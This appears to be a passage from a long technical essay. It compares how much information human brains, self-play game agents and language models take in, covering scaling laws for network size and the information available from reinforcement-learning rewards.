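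Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research estimated in 1986 how much people remember. Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then answered questions minutes or days later. He often compared their scores with those of people who had never seen or heard the material. He converted the difference into bits (a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely) and divided by the time spent memorising.

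People remembered about 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, this comes to a little over 10⁹ bits, so the brain has very roughly 100,000 synapses for each bit it remembers. Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten, and it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, note that Landauer's work drew a detailed critique, to which he replied. Their own best guess is that an adult has learned 12.5 million bits about their native language, with a range from 0.8 million to 41 million. Word meanings account for 12 million of these, assuming a person knows 40,000 words and needs 300 bits for each meaning. Syntax, the rules for putting words together, needs only about 700 bits. This crude guess suggests that adults who struggle with foreign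 grammar have enough room to store it.

### The reply from raw sensory input

People remember only a tiny part of what reaches their senses, but the rest may still teach them something. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the optic nerve from one eye can carry up to about 100 million bits per second. Over 80 years, at 16 waking hours a day, it could carry 1.7 × 10¹⁷ bits. They also estimate that specifying the strength of every synapse, at 5 bits each, would take 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, one eye could deliver more than 300 times as much data as all the synapses could hold, so the brain no longer looks too large for the amount of experience it receives.

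Raw input can be useful even when nobody explains it. A label that puts a picture into one of 1,000 equally likely classes provides only about 10 bits of information. Hinton (2010), in *Learning to represent visual input*, points out that a network trained to model the whole picture gets much more information from each one, so about a million unlabelled pictures can be enough to train 100 million parameters. Children have to learn largely without labels. *A critique of pure learning* mentions an AI system that trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked one question every waking second would need almost six months to collect that many.

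Zheng and Meister doubt that much of the raw input leaves a lasting trace. They calculate that people take in and act on only about 10 bits per second. An expert typist copying a manuscript, for example, types about two five-letter words per second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. Someone learning at this rate for 100 years without sleep would acquire 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. This is about 30 times Landauer's figure, but less than a ten-thousandth of what the synapses could hold.

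Zheng and Meister also consider the objection that the brain learns unconsciously from everything it sees. In one experiment, growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. Zheng and Meister suppose that the kittens saw lines within only 40 of the possible 360 degrees. Even if the kittens' brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log₂(360/40), or about 3 bits.

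The kittens are a convenient example for this argument because the range of angles in a striped room takes very little information to describe. A person who learns to recognise thousands of faces and objects presumably learns much more. Zheng and Meister concede that nobody can disprove the general idea of unconscious learning, since experimenters can only use an animal's behaviour, which is slow, to find out what it has learned.

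The lifetime total is therefore anywhere from about 10⁹ bits, if only explicit memories count, to more than 10¹⁷, if everything the eyes deliver counts. Much of the visual input is repetitive, so the useful amount must be well below the upper figure, but nobody knows how far below. So we can't tell from the number of synapses whether the brain is large or small for its data.

### Complementary learning systems

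New learning can damage old knowledge by changing the connections that hold it, even when there is spare capacity. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that mammals deal with this problem by having two learning systems. The hippocampus and nearby regions learn quickly, while the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain responsible for most perception, language and thought, learns slowly.

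Much of the evidence comes from people with amnesia. A patient known as HM had an operation that removed large parts of his hippocampal system. Afterwards he had profound difficulty remembering new events and had lost memories from the weeks and months before it, but his older memories seemed intact. People with such damage can still learn skills, such as tracing a figure they see in a mirror, through practice.

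Animal experiments suggest that memories gradually become independent of the hippocampus. In one, rats received electric shocks in a particular place. If researchers damaged the hippocampus within a day, the rats later showed no sign of remembering the place. If researchers waited longer, the rats remembered it much better, even though forgetting over the longer delay should have weakened the memory.

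McClelland and colleagues explain this as follows, using a meeting with a stranger as an example.

1. The meeting produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex. The connections there change slightly, but not enough to store the event.
2. The hippocampus receives a compressed version of the pattern. Its connections change much more, so it can store the meeting after one or a few exposures.
3. When the person sees the stranger's face again, part of the pattern returns. The hippocampus fills in the rest and sends it back to the neocortex, and the person remembers the name.
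4. The hippocampus also reactivates recent patterns during rest and sleep, which is called replay. Each time, the neocortical connections change a little more.
5. Eventually, the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

This may take years, and McClelland and colleagues argue that the slowness is useful. They trained a small artificial network on facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly and a salmon has scales. They used interleaved training, which mixes all the facts together and adjusts the network only slightly after each one. Adjustments that suited just one fact tended to cancel out, while those that suited many facts added up. After 500 passes, the network had learned to represent similar living things in similar ways. Large adjustments would have made it follow the latest example instead of what the examples had in common.

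Replay lets a brain mix past events into new experience without those events having to happen again, as McClelland and Goddard describe in *Considerations arising from a complementary learning systems perspective on hippocampus and neocortex*. AI developers use a similar method (see "Catastrophic forgetting"). Like repeated passes over a language model's training text, replay allows more learning from the same data without adding any information.

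There is good evidence for replay within the hippocampus. Researchers recorded 50 to 100 hippocampal nerve cells at once as rats explored a new place. Cells that were active together during the exploration were also active together when the rats slept afterwards, but not when they slept beforehand. In 1995, there was little direct evidence for the next step, in which the hippocampus restores the pattern in the neocortex. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) have since updated the theory, which is influential but not universally accepted.

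### Learning without growth

The human brain is close to its adult size by middle childhood. The number of synapses later falls, because the brain makes too many early in life and then prunes them, as *The Inverted U* describes. An adult who learns 6,000 words between the ages of 20 and 60 therefore fits them into a brain of roughly fixed capacity. The newly qualified taxi drivers are only a partial exception, since the increase in their brains was confined to one small region. MRI scans can't show whether it came from new nerve cells, new connections or supporting cells.

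By Landauer's estimate, the drivers needed very little of that capacity. Those who qualified had studied for about 5,800 hours on average. At 2 bits per second, they would have remembered about 42 million bits, or 5 megabytes, less than a ten-millionth of what all the brain's synapses could hold. Even at 10 bits per second, filling the synapses would take about 1.6 million years. Yet a few years of learning streets seems to have made another kind of memory worse. The brain may have far less usable capacity for a particular kind of learning than its total number of synapses would allow, perhaps because memories compete for the same region or because the brain stores them very redundantly.

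Adults show that a learner can keep learning for decades without growing. Studies of adult learning don't show that a learner with more experience should have a larger brain, because they compare people with different amounts of experience but brains of about the same size. Hoffmann and colleagues could find the best size for a language model because they varied both the number of parameters and the amount of training.

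A comparable experiment would need people with brains of many sizes but otherwise alike, some of whom lived and learned for much longer than others. Comparing species is a poor substitute because they also differ in their senses, bodies and inherited wiring. Even within one life, processing speed and other abilities decline with age, so extra years change more than the amount of data. Childbirth and the energy brains use also limited how large they could become, so the size that evolved need not be the best for learning.

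## Whether the best network size keeps rising when the learner makes its own data

Researchers can test whether the best network size keeps rising by using programs that learn to play games. They build networks of many sizes, let each one generate as much data as the computer allows, and see which size does best for a given amount of computation. In most of the games they have tried, the best size keeps rising as the computation grows. There are informative exceptions, however, and the evidence from language models is less encouraging.

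### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play, starting with the rules but no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes it.

AlphaZero's network takes a board position and outputs both a probability for each possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the final result. These outputs are useless at first because the weights are random. The program then repeats these steps.

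1. From the current position, it searches ahead along many possible lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has seldom tried.
2. It counts how often the search chose each move and uses these counts to pick the move it actually plays. It does this for both players until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
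4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the network's value for each position, v, closer to z, and its move probabilities, p, closer to the proportions in which the search chose the moves, π. It does so by reducing (z − v)² − π · log p, plus a small penalty on large weights.
5. The next games use the adjusted network.

As in AlphaProof, training on the search's results improves the network, which in turn improves the search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small AlphaZero-type program whose chess rating was 1,658 with the network alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

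AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the final version won 28, drew 72 and lost none. During training, it independently discovered the 12 most popular human openings.

A program can therefore go far beyond people without any human examples, at least in board games. But AlphaZero doesn't show that human knowledge holds a program back, since Stockfish's designers gave it a lot of human chess expertise and it was already much stronger than any person. Stockfish evaluated positions more crudely than AlphaZero but made up for it by examining 70 million per second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000.

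Silver and colleagues used the same network design for all three games, so their results don't show whether a larger network would have done better.

### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros (2022) tested this in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* by using the AlphaZero algorithm to train agents for two simpler games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into a vertical grid and try to get four in a row. In Pentago, they try to get five in a row and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. On each turn, a player has at most 7 moves to choose from in Connect Four and 288 in Pentago.

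The networks had between 4 and 256 neurons in each hidden layer. Neumann and Gros repeated each training run six times with different random numbers, then calculated ratings from matches among 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

They used Elo ratings, as chess players do. If two players have strengths s₁ and s₂, the first has an expected score of s₁/(s₁ + s₂), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, so a player with ten times an opponent's strength is rated 400 points higher and should score 91%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that if ratings rise in proportion to the logarithm of computation, strength follows a power law.

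For Connect Four, with N parameters and C operations of computation, Neumann and Gros found:

- strength ∝ N^0.88, if every network trains until more training hardly helps
- strength ∝ C^0.55, if every budget goes to a network of the best size
- best size ∝ C^0.62

The exponents for Pentago were almost the same, at 0.87, 0.55 and 0.63. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies a fully trained network's strength by about 1.84, so the larger network should score 65% against the smaller one.

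The third result follows from the other two. Along the line of best sizes, strength is proportional to both C^0.55 and N^0.88, so N must be proportional to C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. This assumes that every network on the line reaches about the same fraction of the strength it would have after unlimited training. The assumption seems reasonable because the best sizes in the experiments rose at almost exactly the predicted rate.

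Larger networks also needed less data, consistently playing better than smaller ones after training on the same number of positions. Even so, the best use of a larger compute budget was to increase both network size and the number of positions, and to stop training long before the network stopped improving.

If this rule holds for chess and Go, DeepMind could have made AlphaZero stronger with the same computation by using a network up to 100 times larger. Whether it does is very uncertain, because those games are far more complicated and AlphaZero used a different kind of network. A smaller network also has an advantage in timed games, because it evaluates each position faster, leaving more time for search.

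The exact exponents may not carry over to other games either. Neumann and Gros left most training settings untuned, and they consider the existence of power laws more important than the numbers. They calculated from Andy Jones's 2021 experiments on the board game Hex that strength rose as C^1.3, much faster than in their own experiments, and they don't know why.

In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) suggest why larger networks help when data are unlimited. A few positions come up in many games, while most are rare. In Connect Four and Pentago, the hundredth most common position appeared between a fortieth and a hundredth as often as the most common one. The networks learned common positions best, and larger networks made smaller errors on both common and rare ones. An agent that generates more games keeps reaching rarer positions, so a larger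 network has more to learn.

### Starpilot and Craftax

Most tasks, including single-player video games, have no opponent to copy. In October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, which covers two such games, Starpilot and Craftax. Starpilot is a shooting game. In Craftax, the agent explores a map, fights enemies and tries to find its way down through a series of levels. Both games generate new surroundings automatically, so memorising a route doesn't help.

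The average score is a poor measure of progress in such games. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) explain in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* that a Starpilot agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. Zheng and colleagues therefore calculated Elo ratings from wins. Every agent played the same 1,024 versions of the game, and the higher score in each version counted as a win.

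Network size here means the computation a network uses on each observation, because the networks reuse some parameters many times. For compute budgets C from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations, the best size rose as C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax.

They then tested the rule on larger budgets, which few earlier studies had done. At 10¹⁸ operations, the recommended network was 31% too large for Starpilot and 3% too large for Craftax. These errors hardly mattered, since the recommended networks were rated only 8 and 25 points below the best ones.

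At 10¹⁹ operations, Zheng and colleagues trained only networks of the recommended size, so they couldn't check whether another size would have done better. In both games, the agents' ratings were about 80 points lower than predicted. The Craftax agent still scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published agent, though it used 135 billion observations, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent.

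At smaller budgets, the best size in Craftax fell for a while. The larger of two networks did better at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the agent's behavior changed. It first learned to fight enemies, and later to enter the dungeon, which earned more. It could get in without fighting, so it stopped fighting on the first level. The network could reuse the capacity it had needed for fighting, so extra parameters helped little, and a smaller network could be trained on more gameplay for the same computation.

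The agents' success rates at fighting and at entering the dungeon fit this explanation. It also suggests that, in general, larger networks are useful only if the agent adds new skills to its old ones. If it replaces the old skills, as the delivery robot discussed earlier replaces its knowledge of one city with knowledge of another, its existing network may be large enough.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a scaling law may not exist for every environment. They tested only one learning algorithm, and an agent trained with another might not have given up fighting so readily.

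### Longer tasks need more data

Hilton and colleagues had earlier found that the exponent for the best size varied widely between tasks. It was about 0.40 to 0.65 in three simple video games, including Starpilot, 0.76 in a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and 0.66 to 0.80 in a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. The measurements were rough, and the researchers couldn't rule out that careful tuning would give about 0.5 in every case.

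They used the toy task to study the horizon, which is roughly how far back the learning algorithm credits actions for a reward. The agent saw one digit at a time and immediately got a reward of 1 for a correct label. Only the latest action affected the reward, but the researchers made the algorithm credit earlier actions too, up to a horizon of 256 steps. This misplaced credit added noise to the learning signal, so the agent had to see more digits to average it out.

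An agent needed about a + b × h digits to reach 99% accuracy, where h is the horizon and a and b depend on the network. For long horizons, a is small compared with b × h, so doubling the horizon nearly doubles the data needed.

A longer horizon lowers the best network size for a given amount of computation, but it had little clear effect on how fast the best size grows with computation. If the best size grows as computation to the power 0.5 and the horizon becomes ten times as long, a network of a given size needs ten times the computation to become the best choice. For a fixed amount of computation, the best network is about a third as large, because 10^0.5 is about 3.2.

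Real tasks can be harder than this experiment suggests. The agent's labels didn't affect which digit it saw next, and it never had to explore to find a reward. When an agent spends a week on a project before learning whether it succeeded, its actions change what it sees next and it has to explore. It also gets very little information from each attempt (see "How much a learner can take from each interaction").

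### A hundred times the computation

For comparison, the rule that Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models in 2022 increases parameters and training tokens at the same rate, so the best size rises as C^0.5. With 100 times the computation, the three rules give the following increases.

| System | Best size is proportional to | Increase in network size | Increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|
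| Connect Four and Pentago agents | C^0.62 to C^0.63 | 17 to 18 times | 5.5 to 5.7 times |
| Starpilot and Craftax agents | C^0.43 to C^0.44 | 7.2 to 7.6 times | 13 to 14 times |
| Language models in pretraining | C^0.5 | 10 times | 10 times |

In the board games, for example, 100^0.62 is about 17. Computation is roughly proportional to size times data, so the amount of data grows by a factor of 100/17, or nearly 6. For Starpilot and Craftax, "size" means computation per observation, so those two rows are only roughly comparable with the other two.

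All three rules require more data as well as a larger network. A language model developer who has already used all the available text can't follow them any further, so the data term in the loss formula stays constant.

A game-playing agent can get more data by playing more games, so the developer can divide any increase in computation between a larger network and more experience.

Self-generated data still take computation to produce. In the Connect Four experiments, the agent ran about 300 search steps to choose each move, and generating games took far more computation than adjusting the weights. Computation therefore becomes the limit on both the amount of data and the network size. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* gives a small example. The researchers had one machine with eight graphics processors for two and a half days. They switched to a larger network during training, and the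 larger network caught up with the smaller one but didn't surpass it before time ran out.

The table shows how fast the best size grows, but not how large it is. Hilton and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, the best networks for the video games were consistently smaller than those for modelling text or images, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. They suspect the games' longer horizons are the reason.

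Data can also become the limit again when the environment is slow, as in a laboratory. A larger network would help because it learns more from each observation, but perhaps not much. Hilton and colleagues estimated from their Starpilot results that an infinitely wide network would still need about half as many observations as their largest one to reach the same performance.

### When larger networks stop helping

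In Connect Four, the gains from larger networks ended when the agents played almost perfectly. Neumann and Gros found that the largest networks came within 10 rating points of a program that always finds the best move, so they had little room to improve. In Pentago, the gains also levelled off near the strength of a benchmark player that used a database of perfect moves.

Few useful tasks have such a low ceiling, but performance can become good enough long before it is perfect. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of chess programs. They can already beat any human, so although they may keep improving over many more orders of magnitude of computation, the extra strength has no value to someone who only wants to beat people.

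Larger networks can also perform worse than smaller ones. Neumann and Gros (2024) trained agents on checkers and Oware, a game in which players capture pieces until one side has none left. Ratings rose with network size up to a point, then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with different settings were rated higher.

Neumann and Gros think the cause is how these games end. A Connect Four board fills up in a huge number of ways, but games of Oware and checkers tend to finish with a few pieces in similar places, so the same endings recur often in the training data. In Oware, larger networks evaluated these endings better than smaller networks did, but evaluated the openings worse.

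The largest Oware network learned the openings at first, then partly forgot them late in training while its knowledge of endings kept improving. This is a bad trade for the agent, because good judgement is essential in the opening, whereas a search can find the right move even without a good network when only a few pieces are left.

One possible reason is that the network has to keep relearning the value of opening positions as the agent gets better at the rest of the game, while the result of a nearly finished game is already settled. Neumann and Gros haven't proved this, and removing the late positions from the training data didn't solve the problem. Even with unlimited data, then, a larger network may not help if the learning algorithm doesn't retain what matters (see "Catastrophic forgetting").

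### Reinforcement learning on language models

Unlike AlphaZero, language models start with what they learned from human text. Most studies of their reinforcement learning also use a fixed list of problems, usually in mathematics.

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time. They described the share of problems a model solved, R, with an S-shaped curve:

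R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start and A is the ceiling, which the model approaches but never passes. C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that produces half the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. If B is 2, the model has made 90% of the possible gain when C is three times C_mid.

Khatri and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion parameters and a larger mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters at a time. The larger model had a higher performance ceiling, and it surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

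The training method also affected the ceiling. In one experiment with the smaller model, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting models write longer solutions raised it too. Better methods may therefore raise a network's ceiling further.

It is also hard to predict where a ceiling will be. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a formula that has no ceiling, in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted the observed results very well. Their predictions for mathematics were highly reliable up to about twice the observed computation, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. These experiments can't show whether scores would level off after a hundredfold increase.

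Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied size more directly in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The share of problems that a model got wrong fell approximately as C^−k, where k depends on the number of parameters:

k = K / (1 + N₀/N)

K is the highest possible learning efficiency. A model with N₀ parameters reaches half of K, and one with nine times as many reaches 90%, so increasing the size further could add at most another 10% of K. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the gains shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. For small budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter one because it could complete more training steps.

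Models from the Llama 3 family followed the same formula. This is good evidence that these models' learning efficiency improves less and less as they get larger, but it doesn't establish a maximum useful size. A larger model also begins with more knowledge and can reach a better final result. But Tan and colleagues and Khatri and colleagues compared models by the computation used for reinforcement learning. Including pretraining computation would make the larger models look less efficient.

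Wilhelm and Kao (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* With a fixed compute budget, a larger model can make fewer attempts and fewer weight updates. The best way to split the budget depended on the kind of reward and the test they used to judge the result, so they don't propose a general law.

A fixed list of problems can bring the data limit back. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied how many times a model attempted each problem before an update. The best number rose with the budget, then levelled off. They tried up to 2,048 attempts per problem but saw no improvement beyond 512. They expected this, because more attempts at the same problems can't make up indefinitely for a lack of new ones.

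Tan and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of training, models could repeat a smaller set of problems up to 25 times without a significant loss in performance, but overfitted at 100 times. A developer who wants a much larger model to keep learning will therefore need many new problems. AlphaZero gets them automatically because every game can lead to unfamiliar positions.

Pretraining also continues to matter. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied both stages together in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human chess games, then to write out possible lines of play. Finally, they trained the models by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a complete correct solution and 0 otherwise.

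Starting reinforcement learning too early was wasteful because a poorly pretrained model improved slowly. As the total budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning also grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. From a formula fitted to their results, Shen and colleagues calculated that larger models should become the best choice as budgets increase, and that the best amount of pretraining data for each size stays close to the 2022 rule.

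This result is mixed for learning from experience, because the best network size rises but so does the amount of human data. Models pretrained on more human games also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and the amount of pretraining data affected this more than the number of parameters did.

A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text benefited similarly from more pretraining, though Shen and colleagues didn't vary its size. If the pattern holds for much larger language models, the shortage of human text would slow their progress even with unlimited attempts at new problems. AlphaZero avoided this dependence on human data by starting from random moves. Shen and colleagues consider that impractical for language models at present because a model writing random tokens would almost never produce a correct answer and earn a reward.

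## How much a learner can take from each interaction

Even a model that regularly earns rewards may learn little from each one. In pretraining, a model can learn something from every token. With a pass/fail reward, it learns only whether a whole episode succeeded, and an episode can be thousands of tokens long. If a model learns too little from each attempt, even unlimited experience could be a poor substitute for text.

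### Bits per episode

A pass/fail reward provides at most one bit of information per episode. The average amount depends on the pass rate p, which is the share of attempts that succeed:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 0.5, a pass-or-fail result provides an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1, or 1 bit of information. At 0.01, the average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and the result is rarely a surprise. The average is also about 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 0.99, so making a fairly reliable model very reliable takes many episodes.

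In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compares this with pretraining. If a model has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token can provide up to about 16 bits of information. But most tokens are fairly predictable from the preceding text, so Ord estimates that a model can gain about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

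For reinforcement learning, he assumes episodes of more than 10,000 tokens, since versions of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem. At that length, the model gets less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. An agent working on a software task that takes a person an hour or two might generate a million tokens, and would get less than a millionth of a bit from each.

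Ord concludes that reinforcement learning reduces the information available per unit of computation by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The loss grows as episodes get longer, so it is worst for agents that work independently on large projects. He adds that these figures are upper limits because a model may not learn everything available from either source.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, points out that a reward provides much less than one bit when the pass rate is low. In his example, the answer is one token long. In pretraining, the model sees the correct token and gains −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it had assigned to that token. In reinforcement learning, the model samples a token, and the reward indicates only whether that token was correct.

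| Chance of a correct answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

An untrained model starts in the top row. Patel assumes that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation, so the model would spend most of its training at pass rates where rewards provide almost no information. He bases this assumption on the power laws that describe scaling. But under a power law, each tenfold improvement multiplies the total computation by the same factor, so the later improvements would take the most computation. More of the training would therefore happen at useful pass rates than Patel suggests.

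Low pass rates also make learning erratic. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 32 attempts before each update, all 32 fail about 97% of the time. When one succeeds, it causes a large, sudden change in the model. Self-play mostly avoids this, because an opponent of equal strength keeps the pass rate near 50%. Developers can also start with easier problems and make them harder as the model improves.

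### Filling a trillion parameters

Suppose a network has a trillion parameters, each of which can hold 2 bits of learned information. Suppose also that it learns only from pass/fail rewards, and that every episode takes 10,000 tokens and provides a full bit. Filling the network would take 2 × 10¹² episodes, or 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens, which is about 67 times the estimated stock of usable human text.

The agent can generate those tokens itself, so computation would be the limit. At 6 operations per parameter for each token, the training would take at least 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 240 times as many as the largest known training run used. At 3 bits per token, text could fill the same network with 670 billion tokens.

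The assumptions behind this estimate are unrealistic in both directions, so it isn't a forecast. Pass rates are often far from 50%, which would increase the number of episodes needed. But developers usually start with a pretrained network, and an agent can learn from more than the final reward, both of which would reduce that number. A network also doesn't have to be full to be useful. In the board-game experiments, larger networks played better after training on the same number of positions.

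How much information a parameter can store is also uncertain. To check his estimate for pretraining, Ord assumed GPT-4 had about a trillion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. He counted about 30 bits per parameter, enough to store 3 bits per token, which matches his estimate. If only 2 bits per parameter are usable, GPT-4 could have stored only 0.2 bits per token. The gap between text and rewards would be about 15 times smaller, though still very large.

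Actual training runs have used far fewer bits than the example. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that learned by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions, trained on 5.3 million episodes, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*. The model became much better at mathematics, even though the rewards from the whole run, at one bit each, would fit in less than a megabyte. Filling the trillion parameters would take nearly 380,000 such runs.

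### Why so few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a task to completing it almost every time in a few hundred or a few thousand updates. The most likely explanation is that pretraining has already given the model nearly all the knowledge it needs, such as English, algebra and what a proof looks like, so the rewards only have to change how it uses this knowledge. The same method would be hopeless for learning English from scratch, because that takes far more bits of information.

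Some bits are also more useful than others. Pretraining teaches a model to predict details of little use to anyone, such as, in Ord's example, the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. A reward, by contrast, always concerns success at the task. The number of bits can't be all that matters, because fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts gives it a target at every token but usually improves it less than reinforcement learning does.

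*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference between learning from reward and imitating a written solution in terms of signal and noise. A model's attempts at a problem vary in many ways, most of which don't affect the result. Over many attempts, only the features that help are consistently associated with reward, and the effects of the others cancel out. A model that imitates one written solution can't tell which features matter, so it has to learn them all.

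To test this, they left all 7.6 billion parameters of a Qwen2.5 model unchanged and trained a few extra numbers, each of which adjusts many of the network's weights at once in a fixed pattern. With 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the model to imitate written solutions, also with 13 numbers, raised it to only 83%. With 120 numbers, the model scored 95% after reinforcement learning and 84% after imitation.

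The Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would make the task unusually easy. Across six tests, most of them harder, training just the 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, still produced about two-thirds of the improvement from training all the parameters.

These results give little reason to build a larger network just to store what it learns through reinforcement learning. But Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed smaller updates to get close to their best performance, perhaps because they had already learned more. If so, a larger network could be worthwhile for what it learned from text, but the supply of text is limited.

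Ord suspects that the shortage of bits makes models narrower. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers never planned for, from fashion advice to the politics of the Ming dynasty, and new models often had abilities that nobody expected. Reinforcement learning mostly improves the tasks that developers choose. DeepMind's early game-playing systems were superhuman at the games they trained on but useless at others.

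Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, is more optimistic. In the discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said that researchers already see reinforcement learning generalise in practice. He thought the most likely technical reason for AI to disappoint over the next decade would be a failure to generalise combined with a failure to solve continual learning, but he considered this unlikely.

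In another essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's charts that raising a model's score on a mathematics test from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much computation when the model answers, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning during training. He attributes the larger figure partly to how little information rewards provide.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replies that Ord's figure depends on a few points read from charts, and that better methods can change it a lot. In one comparison, an improved training method gained more than twice as much as a standard one from the same proportional increase in computation. Epoch AI agrees that letting a model work for longer is often the more efficient way to improve its results on tasks it can already do. But reinforcement learning also lets a model complete some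 tasks that the earlier model couldn't, however long it worked.

This reply suggests that the number of bits in a reward poorly predicts what a model will be able to do after training, though it doesn't dispute the number itself.

### Getting more from each attempt

An agent can learn more from an episode if it uses information other than the final result, as AlphaZero does when it trains on its own search. A game of chess has three possible results, so the result provides at most 1.6 bits. But if the network assigns equal probability to 32 moves, finding out which one the search ranks highest provides 5 bits, and a game with 80 such positions would provide 400. The agent obtains these bits by using the rules to work out the consequences of many moves, which requires an environment where it can try a move and take it back.

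Scoring partial success could also give a learner more information from each attempt. A reward recorded as a 32-bit number could in theory provide 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Developers can also reward each step of a solution, so that a good start earns some reward even when the final answer is wrong. Patel notes that useful rewards of this kind have been hard to design for language models.

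Written feedback can be much more specific than a score. If a 100-line program fails and each line is equally likely to be at fault, an error message that identifies the line provides 6.6 bits of information beyond the fact that the program failed. The model has to understand the message, which it learns to do from text.

Self-distillation turns such feedback into a lesson for every token:

1. The model attempts a task and receives feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution.
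2. A copy of the model reads the feedback and calculates how probable each token in the original attempt should have been.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that, without seeing the feedback, its own probabilities move towards those of the copy.

Self-distillation makes tokens that look like mistakes in light of the feedback less probable, and changes the rest of the attempt little. This only works if the model can identify its mistakes once it has the feedback. Researchers also use self-distillation to reduce forgetting (see "Catastrophic forgetting").

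People learn a great deal that has nothing to do with a final reward. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur starting another company. Whether her previous company succeeded or failed is a very small part of what she learned from it. She also saw how customers, employees and competitors behaved. An AI agent could do something similar by learning to predict its observations, as Silver and Sutton propose with their world model. It would then learn from every observation, as a language model learns from every token in pretraining.

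### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

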